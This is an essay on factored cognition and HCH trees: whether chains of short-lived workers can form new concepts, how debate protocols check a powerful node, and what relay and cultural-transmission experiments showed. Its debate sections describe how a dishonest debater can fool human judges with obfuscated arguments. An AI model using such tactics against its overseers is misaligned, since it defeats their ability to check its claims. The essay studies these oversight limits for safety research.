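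Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used Mathlib to study what mathematicians single out as important. Mathlib contributors often begin a file by listing its main theorems and definitions. Gangloff could predict fairly well which theorems they listed from features available as soon as a theorem was proved, such as the length of its statement and how long a chain of earlier results its proof relied on. Between a listed theorem and an unlisted one from the same area, Gangloff's method picked the listed one 78% of the time. Adding data on how much later work used the theorems didn't improve the predictions.

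For definitions, similar features identified the listed one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model judge identified it 55% of the time, although it had reached 76% on theorems from their statements alone. Counting how often later work used a definition worked better, at 68%. Gangloff concluded that people value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they enable, so only definitions need to be judged in hindsight.

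The language model was fairly small and from 2024, so a current one might do better. The contributors' lists are also an imperfect record of which definitions matter. That may be why even later use predicts the lists only moderately well. But the contrast with theorems is large, and it fits the earlier example of prime numbers, whose definition doesn't show why anyone would care about them.

This is a serious problem for propose and evaluate. A judge who reads definitions and picks the promising ones may do little better than chance, let alone make only one mistake in 10,000. Gangloff suggests that AI systems exploring mathematics keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. A tree could do the same by giving each candidate to a group of workers with unsolved problems, but testing all ten million suggestions with 20 workers each would take 200 million workers. A quick first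 judgement that removed at least the obviously useless suggestions would avoid most of this work.

A tree could also learn how to judge concepts. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents EvoAbstract, a method that uses a language model to write small programs that score mathematical concepts. A search guided by these scores was significantly better at discovering concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than one guided by fixed scoring rules. Such scores might help a tree with its first selection, at least in areas similar to those already tested.

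#### Definitions that improve under attack

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, described a different way to arrive at good definitions in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). On his account, mathematicians often start with a rough definition, try to prove something with it, and revise it when a counterexample turns up.

His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A square picture frame with slanted joints at its corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

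Lakatos thought it more useful to ask which step of the proof fails for these solids than to declare that they aren't polyhedra. He called such exclusions "monster-barring", and they teach mathematicians very little, since the next counterexample will need another one. A well-known proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This works for a cube but not for the picture frame or the hollow cube. So the proof applies to solids whose surface can be flattened in this way, and that condition becomes a new definition. Mathematicians can find it by examining where the proof fails, without guessing in advance that flattening is important.

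Workers could divide up much of this process. One could look for counterexamples, another could find the step where a counterexample breaks the proof, and a third could turn the condition that step requires into a definition. Each task is fairly small, and the definition comes with a proof that uses it, so the tree has some evidence from the start that the definition is useful. Numbers of the form a + b√−5 are a similar case, since the failure of unique factorisation there shows which property of primes the original theorem needed.

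But the process has to start with a conjecture and an attempted proof. The idea of flattening a solid was an insight, and the counterexamples only helped mathematicians understand it. The revisions Lakatos described also took more than a century. A tree might go through them faster, but each change would have to reach every branch that relied on the old definition.

### Could a tree have matched Ramanujan?

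Alex Zhu raised a broader objection in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century who compiled nearly 3,900 results, most of them identities and equations. Many were new, and mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. He credited his abilities to his family's goddess and said he saw scrolls of mathematics in visions.

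Zhu agreed that explicit, step-by-step reasoning is enough to check Ramanujan's results, but doubted that it could have produced them. Christiano had hoped that a tree could "epistemically dominate" other reasoners, which means roughly that it would know whatever they know. But a tree that can't replicate Ramanujan's intuitions would know less than an AI theorem prover that reasoned the way he did.

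In Zhu's example, a street has houses numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers of the houses to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x if n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When a friend asked how he did it, he said he had known as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

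A tree could easily find the answer to the original question. The condition means that x² must equal n(n + 1)/2, so 451 workers could each try one value of n, and the one with 288 would find that x is 204. Finding Ramanujan's general solution takes a few more steps. Multiplying the equation by 8 and adding 1 to both sides turns it into (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians know how to solve with continued fractions. The continued fraction for the square root of 2 is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). The fractions you get by cutting it off at successive points begin with 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. In every second fraction, the top is 2n + 1 and the bottom is 2x. So 17/12 gives a street of 8 houses with x = 6, and 577/408 gives the street of 288.

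A commenter on Zhu's post used this derivation to argue that people exaggerate Ramanujan's flashes of insight. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute, and the step from there to continued fractions is standard. Continued fractions were also a major theme of Ramanujan's work. The commenter cited Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan had even recorded, years before his famous remark about 1729, that it is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways.

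This reply helps the case for HCH, because if Ramanujan worked out every step, a tree could in principle take the same steps one at a time. But the commenter explains his speed by saying that someone who spends hundreds or thousands of hours on one area of mathematics starts to see such connections quickly, and no worker in a tree has that much time. The tree would have to replace Ramanujan's practice with something like a search for promising transformations or an index of equations that mathematicians know how to solve. An index would have been enough for the street puzzle, because Pell's equation was already well known, but not for the results that opened new areas.

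Wei Dai thought it plausible that a tree could match an AI theorem prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. He guessed that the tree would have to reverse engineer the prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason the same way. Christiano had assumed that a tree would need only a fixed multiple of the resources of whatever it was trying to match, but Wei Dai saw no reason to expect this. The prover's methods might be opaque and convoluted, and understanding them might require new theory, such as a good account of how to reason about mathematical statements that one can't yet prove or disprove.

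Suppose a method takes a million worker-days. A tree that needs ten times as much work to match it would take ten million worker-days. If the work instead grows with the square of the original amount, the tree would take a trillion. Wei Dai thought the work could easily grow faster than any fixed power. A tree might therefore be able to find every concept that Ramanujan could and still be far too slow to compete with a system that had his intuition.

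Another commenter suggested a weaker goal for some purposes: the tree could label any method it can't understand within its budget as problematic and accept only the others. This might be enough to prevent the use of a dangerous system, but the tree then couldn't use that system's discoveries.

### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano's guess about the ten-level tree, in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, gives some idea of the resources he had in mind, though he said the result would depend on the person and was hard to know. The tree's 1.1 billion worker-days equal about 110,000 careers of 40 years each. That is probably more work than people put into mathematics and physics between Newton and Einstein, so the total labour seems generous.

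The limit of ten queries per worker is more restrictive. Suppose the worker at the top uses one query to ask for a new concept. The subtree below that query contains about 111 million workers, of whom 100 million are at the bottom. If every worker uses all her queries to collect suggestions, the subtree produces 100 million suggestions. If one in a million is good, there will be about a hundred good ones. But each worker above the bottom must choose among ten suggestions without help, because she has already used all her queries.

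If each of them instead uses five queries to collect suggestions and five to check them, only 390,625 workers at the bottom make suggestions. The tree can expect 0.4 good ones, so it will probably find none. But more than 110 million workers can check the suggestions, or about 280 for each. If good ideas are as rare as one in a million, a tree of this size can search widely or judge carefully, but it can't do both in a single step. It would have to reach such ideas through smaller ones that occur to workers more often.

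Getting to general relativity would take many such ideas, including rates of change, geometry on curved surfaces and ways of describing curvature that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Pointers matter here because each search has to start from what the earlier ones found, and a full account of those findings would soon be too long for a single question.

Cousin_it asked what a typical day would look like. This is fairly easy to answer for the bottom level, where a worker might make one suggestion or test a definition on one example. A day at the middle levels is harder to picture. A worker there might have to choose between two definitions of curvature when she only learned that morning what a derivative is. She could ask helpers to test both definitions on particular surfaces, but she would have to decide which surfaces to try.

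## Could one powerful node do the conceptual step alone?

Perhaps the tree should leave the conceptual step to one node with more time, memory or training than the others. A worker who learned this morning what a derivative is will struggle to choose between two definitions of curvature, but after ten years of geometry she would probably find it easy. The better-equipped node would come up with curved spacetime, and ordinary workers would calculate the orbits, test the examples and write the chapters.

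How much this helps the other workers depends on where the node keeps the concept and what it gives them. They can study and share a written explanation, but if they get only answers, they have to go back to the node whenever they need the concept.

### Longer lives, saved workers and trained models

The simplest powerful node is a person with more time to think. She keeps the concept in her memory, but the other nodes receive only what she writes down before her time runs out. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. On that view, a tree of people who each work for one day is at best a substitute for her, useful because nobody can collect enough examples of people thinking for that long to train on.

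Ought describes a method called iteration, which approximates one long-lived worker with a chain of short-lived ones. Each worker receives the problem, the previous worker's partial answer and the number of workers still to come. The chain can think and revise for years, but it keeps the concept only if workers can record it in notes that each successor has time to read. Ought also points out that if a real worker's clock stops while she waits for her helpers, she can keep thinking and so accidentally exceed the time limit.

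Strong HCH lets others consult a persistent worker repeatedly. In Ought's design, each reply creates a new version of the worker, and the older versions stay available. A thousand people could each ask a question of the version who had just understood curvature. Follow-up questions can also build on one another. If each allows 15 more minutes of thought, a thousand in a row give the worker 250 hours. The concept stays in the worker's mind, and the others get answers and a pointer to her. This design requires copying the worker, which is possible with software but not with real people.

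The third possibility is a distilled model. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described each round of distillation as adding a level to the tree that one model can imitate, until the model can imitate a very large tree.

Such a model holds its concepts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, works in a similar way. A search looks ahead through possible moves, a network learns to predict what the search finds, and the next search uses the network to look further. AlphaGo gives its user a very good move, but no account of what makes the position strong. A language model could write an explanation if asked, but training it to give the right answers doesn't ensure that the explanation describes how its weights produce them.

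### What is the tree for, then?

Rafael Harth asked why the process would still need a human if nodes were persistent. Late in training, a person can consult a model that may already be more capable than she is. In weak HCH, every consultation starts afresh, so she has to split the question and combine the replies. In strong HCH, she can return to the same copy, so she could give it the whole question and write "please continue" until it had finished.

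The only splitting anyone can be sure of is the person's own. At the levels below, researchers only suppose that the model does something similar, because it learned to imitate people who split questions. If the next model learns from someone who writes "please continue", they can no longer suppose even that. The scheme is then just one model supervising the next, with more time to think than the model it supervises. Harth allowed that this might work, but it would no longer be factored cognition.

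HCH divides thinking into small steps mainly for safety. This is an inefficient way to think, but people accepted it because they hoped that small steps by well-meaning workers would be easier to trust than a long train of thought inside a machine. If the machine has the long train of thought anyway, the tree is still inefficient but gives little reassurance.

Designers could tell the person not to do this, or limit the number of follow-ups. Without follow-ups or pointers, the tree is weak HCH again. Each additional follow-up lets the node build more understanding that nobody else can see. Harth concluded that strong HCH may trade security for capability, although its supporters had presented it as a straightforward improvement.

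The objection is weaker against a long-lived human, since people have some experience of choosing whom to trust. It is strongest against a model that finds a concept no tree of people could have reached. Such a concept didn't come from small human steps, so the safety argument based on those steps doesn't apply to it.

### Letting the tree check

One reply to Harth is that the tree doesn't need to trust the node if it can check the node's output. This works well in mathematics, because workers can check a definition and its rules of use in the same way no matter who or what produced them.

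Outside mathematics, the tree would have to evaluate the node's arguments, which may be nearly as hard as finding the concept. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano proposed studying how workers can quickly evaluate experts' arguments. He thought this only looks much easier than solving problems from scratch, because a group that can evaluate arguments can create them far more easily. If he is right, a tree that can check the node's arguments could eventually have found the concept itself. The node would still be valuable, mainly because it would save the tree an enormous search.

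Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is one method of checking. Two AI systems argue over an answer, then over one step in the argument for it, and so on until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. A debate therefore follows one path down a tree that HCH would explore in full. The hope was that an honest debater would always know which path leads to the mistake.

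### An error that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One new rule relies on a persistent node. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so a dishonest debater can't easily change what an ambiguous statement meant.

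They found no rule that stops what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest example is that you can know a number has factors without knowing what they are. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run a similar test on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen because its factors are extremely hard to find.

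Suppose a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it except RSA-2048 itself. At least one claim is false, but her opponent would have to learn something about the factors to say which. If he guesses, she splits the range he chose in two and makes the same kind of claim again. Almost every range he could end up in contains no factor.

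Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool anyone in practice, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments worried them more. A dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it's wrong. The claim also supports her answer and sounds like something an honest person would say. After she has done this many times, either her answer is correct or she has a collection of false claims that support it. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

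Honest arguments can look very similar to dishonest ones. Two honest examples had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 74%. With 300 steps, it is 5%. Spot checks don't help much, because someone who checks 1,000 random steps in an argument of a million will miss a single error 99.9% of the time.

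New concepts make this problem worse. An expert's concepts allow her to argue briefly, but she may trust them because of long experience that she can't turn into an argument. A layperson needs a version without those concepts, which may be extremely long because their definitions have to be written out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* says that, similarly, an argument that is short for an AI model can be too long for the model even to write out in a form people can judge. The expert may not be able to find the mistakes in the long version herself, because it has little in common with how she thinks.

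A powerful node could therefore know it was right about curved spacetime and still be unable to convince workers who lack the concept, because they couldn't tell its argument from an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws, either because it is fairly small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions are not supported by such arguments, and they expected amplification to have the same limit as debate.

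### Betting on where the error is

Later debate protocols are designed so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to the estimate's error. A human judgement settles the last round.

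Suppose the prover makes 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. The prover will almost certainly choose a true one, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the estimator keeps her reward very small without finding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about this game. An honest prover can win if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, which means roughly that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. And whatever a dishonest prover does, some estimator can keep her average reward low with a limited amount of extra computation, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can settle her subclaims. (The version from July 2026 corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.)

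Only the second result deals with obfuscation, and it has important limits. The bound on the estimator's computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, with one factor rising from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. The proof's method for constructing the estimator needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong answer to a particular one.

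*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the last of these limits. In its example, people will accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The prover says that 66 qualify. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so an opponent who picks one at random has more than a one in four chance of exposing her. If she had said 50, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and the opponent's chance of picking it would be only one in 50.

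In their protocol, the opponent first calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive the prover's argument is to errors. For the 66 papers ρ is about 4, and for the 50 papers it is 50. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the debate moves to that one. He can calculate the probabilities for this choice without knowing which subclaims are false. At each level, a false claim then leads to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so the chance of exposure after d levels is at least 1/ρ^d.

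With ρ at 4 and five levels, a single debate has a one in 1,024 chance of catching the lie, so several thousand debates will almost certainly catch it. That is far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of an argument that splits every claim into 99 parts. The guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does.

A proof allows no such reduction, because every step has to be right. If each claim splits into two that must both be true, ρ is 2. After ten levels there are 1,024 steps at the bottom, and catching a single error takes on the order of 1,024 debates. Li and colleagues showed that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs on the order of ρ^d questions, so this isn't a weakness of their rules.

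*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method with no opponent, in which a single powerful node proves its answers to a much weaker checker. According to Li and colleagues, this works if a small fraction of wrong human answers would not change the result, or if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. There is no obvious reason to expect human judgements to follow such a pattern.

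Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could write Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims for a computer to check, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Together, these methods would cover a lot of what a powerful node might discover. A tree could accept a theorem about curvature because of a Lean proof, and a claim about the orbits of planets because hundreds of observations agree with it. Long informal arguments in which every step matters are harder. The new protocols reject these even when they are correct, so the tree would avoid being fooled but would also reject some good concepts.

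### Searching for the text itself

Barnes and Christiano pointed to a different approach, which Christiano called "learning the prior". People would look for a text that conveys what the model knows, so that they could use that knowledge themselves. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) uses photographs of dogs to explain a simplified version.

People have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky is on snow. They want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that a picture with a lot of white at the bottom shows a husky. That rule fits all the labelled photographs but fails when a husky is on grass. A person would be much more likely to guess that "husky" means a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

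The method searches for a text Z that makes this sum as large as possible:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability people give to the correct label y for photograph x if they take the text as true. The sum is over all the labelled photographs. The table uses invented numbers for ten photographs of huskies, and its logarithms are base 10.

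| Text | Log prior | Fit to ten photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| A husky is any dog in a picture with a white lower half | −6.0 | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Choose one of ten breeds at random | −0.3 | −10.0 | −10.3 |

The first two texts fit equally well, but people find the first more plausible, so it is chosen. People then use it to label some of the new photographs, and a model trained to imitate them labels the rest. Models also judge texts in place of people during the search, since nobody could judge every candidate by hand. No one has to look at more than one photograph at a time, which suits workers with short lifetimes.

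If the search succeeds, a tree's workers can read the concept, object to it and attach it to their questions, so Harth's objection is much weaker. The score also measures what a definition enables its readers to do, which was the better guide to important definitions in Gangloff's data.

A strange but correct idea can also win. Suppose people without calculus give the idea of curved spacetime a one in a billion chance, so it starts 9 points behind. If it improves their predictions by a tenth of a point per observation, it catches up after 90 observations.

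But someone or something still has to find the text. Barnes notes that searching over long strings of words is hard because there are no gradients to guide the search, as there are when adjusting a network's weights. She suggests having people propose texts and training a model to imitate their proposals, but this brings back the problem of ideas that almost never occur to anyone.

Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words, such as skills that exist only in a trained brain. Barnes imagines a blind person trying to label the photographs. Written instructions would have to take them through calculations on individual pixels. It would be far easier to give them a network with notes attached, such as "this part responds to floppy ears". They could use that part without knowing how it works, just as a worker can use a rule without reading its proof.

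The notes could be wrong, though. Somebody might label the part that detects snow as the part that detects huskies, and nobody would notice the mistake from the first set of photographs. Barnes hopes people would find it implausible for a husky detector to respond when the parts that detect ears, fur and tails don't. There is some evidence that people can learn from a network this way. Barnes reports that the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the parts of various vision networks respond to, learned a lot about identifying dog breeds from playing with it.

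### When the best text is too long to read

The text that scores highest may be far longer than anyone could read. Christiano imagined a library of books about the world. Two models would debate what to predict if everything in the library were true, quoting short passages to the judge. A tree could do the same job by dividing the library among its workers.

A library of trillions of words might be too long to write down. In that case, a second model could produce any passage on request, and the library would exist only as the text that model would write. Christiano doubted that this would work with ordinary running text. He preferred a structure in which each complicated idea refers to slightly simpler ones, down to ideas that a person can read directly, so that the model unpacks only one step at a time. The search would then look for a compact code inside the model that represents a good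 library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats how to represent this background knowledge as the central issue.

This structure closely resembles a glossary with pointers, and it has the same weakness as the powerful node. The concept is back inside a model's weights, and people see only the passages they ask for. To trust a prediction, they have to trust a long argument from the library to that prediction, and the argument could contain an error that nobody can find. The method therefore protects people most when the best text is short enough for one person to read and use.

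## What happened when people passed ideas on in short written messages?

Several groups of researchers tested whether people could use short written messages from strangers. In some experiments, each person worked on a hard problem for a few minutes and left notes for the next person. In others, people explained a concept or a game to someone who didn't know it. People passed on simple concepts and games with little loss, but solved few of the hard problems.

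### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, which Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes she passed her code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen any of the work. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could check.

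A simple example of such a problem is counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. It becomes easy once someone thinks to ask how many ways there are if no number in the sum may exceed some limit. With a limit of 50, either the sum contains a 50 and the remaining numbers add up to 50, or it doesn't and the limit is effectively 49. Each answer is therefore the total of two easier ones, and a short program can fill in a table of them. A player without this idea can only list the sums, of which there are 190,569,291. The idea fits in a sentence, and a later player who read it could program the table in ten minutes.

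In all, 103 programmers took part. They started 40 problems and solved four.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because many relays probably ended too early to be a good test of the method. Ought counted 281 turns across the 40 problems, so the average problem received about seven turns, or 70 minutes of work. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems attracted only a handful of players. In one relay, three players in a row quickly built on one another's work and got the answer. In another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

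But extra turns didn't always help. The longest relay had 41 players, who spent a total of almost seven hours on the problem. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the code was still wrong when the last player finished. The program had become so large that nobody could find the bug in ten minutes.

A player who commented on the write-up described a similar difficulty with the notes. For some problems, he opened a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took his whole turn. This is a smaller version of the worry about scientists who spend their lives catching up. The player felt most useful when someone had left him a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

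Ought blamed several things besides the time limit. Players usually took a few turns to switch from solving as much as they could themselves to making things easier for the next player. Their programming skills varied widely, and some couldn't have solved the problems alone even with unlimited time. They also couldn't tell whether to trust code from strangers. Copies of one capable person would have less trouble with skill and trust, though a copy can still introduce a bug.

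Players invented some remedies. They labelled notes so that others could skip them, wrote tests for parts of the program, and kept lists of tasks that were ready to start. Some spent their turns tidying the document. A commenter suggested telling one player in every few to do only that, because someone who starts writing code and gives up halfway has already used most of her time. A player replied that people in at least one relay had had the same idea and written it into the notes.

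Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced. They had made no careful comparison, and Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were at fault. The players in a relay also form a chain rather than a tree. They could read everything their predecessors had written, so the experiment mainly tested what happens when people have too little time for the messages they receive.

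### Ninety seconds per question

Ought also tried a tree, in which each participant saw one small question at a time, generally for 90 seconds, and could answer it or ask others a smaller one. In seven one-hour sessions, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations used it to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

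Ought found that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The sessions were too short, so participants finished only a few questions. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It described the method as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much a participant could read and write, for example to 400 characters, and letting her think for as long as she liked. A worker who has an hour to consider a two-line definition of a concept can try it on examples and work out rules for using it, but 90 seconds is too short for that.

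The questions didn't require new concepts, and everybody could already read English well. Ought said that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of factored cognition. It planned to save time by letting some participants see everything and answer the subquestions that others could obviously have split up. The group could then concentrate on the subquestions where this was in doubt.

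### Judging an argument one step at a time

Christiano hoped that a search could generate many suggestions and that workers who can't often produce good ideas might still recognise them. Ought's next experiment is relevant to this hope, although its participants judged claims about film reviews rather than definitions.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment in which an expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that she thought at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. She then built an argument for the claim, even if she thought it was false, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the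 group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The table gives the results at the settings that worked best. The larger arguments had about four steps on average.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Separate steps of a larger argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

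People who each saw a fragment could sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave much worse results. With one of them, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, and the group accepted a quarter of the true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also couldn't show that the larger arguments worked better than a claim with a few quotations, which is the comparison that matters most for a tree.

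The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the critic meant as a comment on their behaviour. Anyone who read the review could tell that they were adults, because one had finished college and other details also suggested it. But those details were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only about 200 characters to answer in, so no quotation that fit was enough to refute the claim.

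True claims failed for a similar reason. A critic can show that he likes a film by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, without writing one quotable sentence of praise. Ought hoped that larger arguments would capture such things. They might, but somebody would have to turn the paragraph's effect into claims, which is hard in much the same way as writing down a scientist's sense that a line of research is no longer promising.

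Some limits came from the rules and could be removed. The second expert could only quote, so she could not point out when an argument lacked evidence. At the settings Ought used to study errors, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they overlooked missing evidence. Letting the second expert write that evidence was missing might have prevented several of these mistakes.

Even the best result in the table is far from what a large search would need. If one suggestion in a million is good, a judge who wrongly accepts one bad suggestion in 25 will accept 40,000 bad ones for each good one. Trained judges with better instructions would make fewer errors, but their error rate would have to be several hundred times lower just to match the imagined judge who errs once in 10,000.

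Evans (2020) announced the findings on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked whether these were Ought's last results on factored cognition, since they did not seem very conclusive and he could find no later ones. The page showed no reply to his question.

### Explaining a concept to one other person

Psychologists have had better results with simpler material. For *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) recruited 224 people online and put them in pairs. In each pair, a teacher clicked through 50 computer-generated pictures, such as flowers or bugs, to learn which belonged to a made-up species. For example, a flower might belong if it had purple petals or thorns. The teacher then explained the species to a student in an online chat. Afterwards, both tried to pick out its members among 50 new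 pictures, without being able to look at the chat again.

This is almost exactly the test of whether a concept has reached a fresh worker, since the student had seen no labelled examples and had to apply the words to new cases. On average, students scored only 5.3 percentage points below their teachers. Learning from the conversation also took 57 seconds less than learning from the pictures, though teachers had to click on every picture, even those they didn't need.

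Some concepts lost more in transmission than others, mostly because a few teachers described them oddly. One teacher described "bugs without wings" as being like a worm with a straightened body, while most people mentioned wings. In an HCH tree, the sender and receiver are copies of one person, so an odd description would probably mean the same thing to both.

The students also inherited their teachers' errors. On average, a student disagreed with her own teacher about 11 of the 50 new pictures. When Chopra and colleagues compared her with another student's teacher for the same species, the number rose to about 13.5. A teacher who had learned the wrong rule could therefore pass it on quite faithfully. Checking only whether the workers in a tree agree about a concept would miss such errors. It would be better to test the workers on cases where somebody knows the right answer.

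The experiment was easier than passing a note down a tree in two ways. First, the rules combined things that everyone could already name, such as petals and thorns, so the teacher had to discover which features mattered but didn't need a new way of describing flowers. Second, the teacher and student could talk back and forth. Teachers sent 1,012 messages about the species without being asked, and the pairs exchanged another 1,751 in the discussion that followed. In weak HCH, the student would have had only what the teacher wrote first.

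### Eight players and one note

Someone who can't question the sender of a message may still be able to learn by trying things out. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had 80 people play ten simple video games, in ten chains of eight players. The games were new to nearly all of them. The instructions mentioned only the arrow keys and the space bar, so players had to find out for themselves what the coloured blocks did and how to win. Each player had two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next player, who read it, kept it on the screen while playing, and could edit it before passing it on. Players earned more if their successor did well.

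The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation completed about one and a half more levels than the one before, and later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average solo player in roughly the same number of lives. The chains were also slow to learn the games that solo players learned slowly. Splitting the learning among eight people connected by short notes therefore hindered progress very little, even though every new player had to start again at the first level while solo players continued from where they had died.

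The notes were short, typically two sentences from the first player and six from the eighth. About a fifth of the editing was deletion, and people who had done well in a game changed more of the note than people who had struggled. This helped when a weak player joined a chain. She might fail the first level of a game that her predecessor had finished, but she usually left most of the note alone, so the next player could often master the game again.

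One chain's note on a game about eating coloured squares is an example of a rule of use written by ordinary people. A player had worked out that players should start with the colour that has the fewest squares, and added an example with two green squares and five yellow ones. The finished note also included advice that the reader needn't eat all the squares, and instructions for when two colours were equally common. It didn't explain why the strategy works, but a reader could follow it and see within seconds whether she was winning.

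It is unclear how much of the success depended on letting players edit an existing note. Tessler and colleagues pointed out that editing makes it hard to lose knowledge by accident, and that knowledge might not have accumulated in the same way if each player had written a message from scratch. In a tree, the closest equivalent would be a pointer to a shared text that keeps every version.

### Why a note worked for games and not for programs

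Relay players and game players did similar things, and both could edit what they inherited. A few differences probably explain most of the gap between them.

Game players received about six sentences, which left nearly all of their time for playing, while relay players sometimes received ten pages. Game players could also check a note against the game. If the note said yellow squares were harmless but touching one killed the player, she had a second life and could correct the note. A relay player who inherited a faulty line of code got a wrong answer at the end, with no sign of where the fault was. Each game player also learned the whole game again, with help, whereas a relay player had to continue from the middle of someone else's work.

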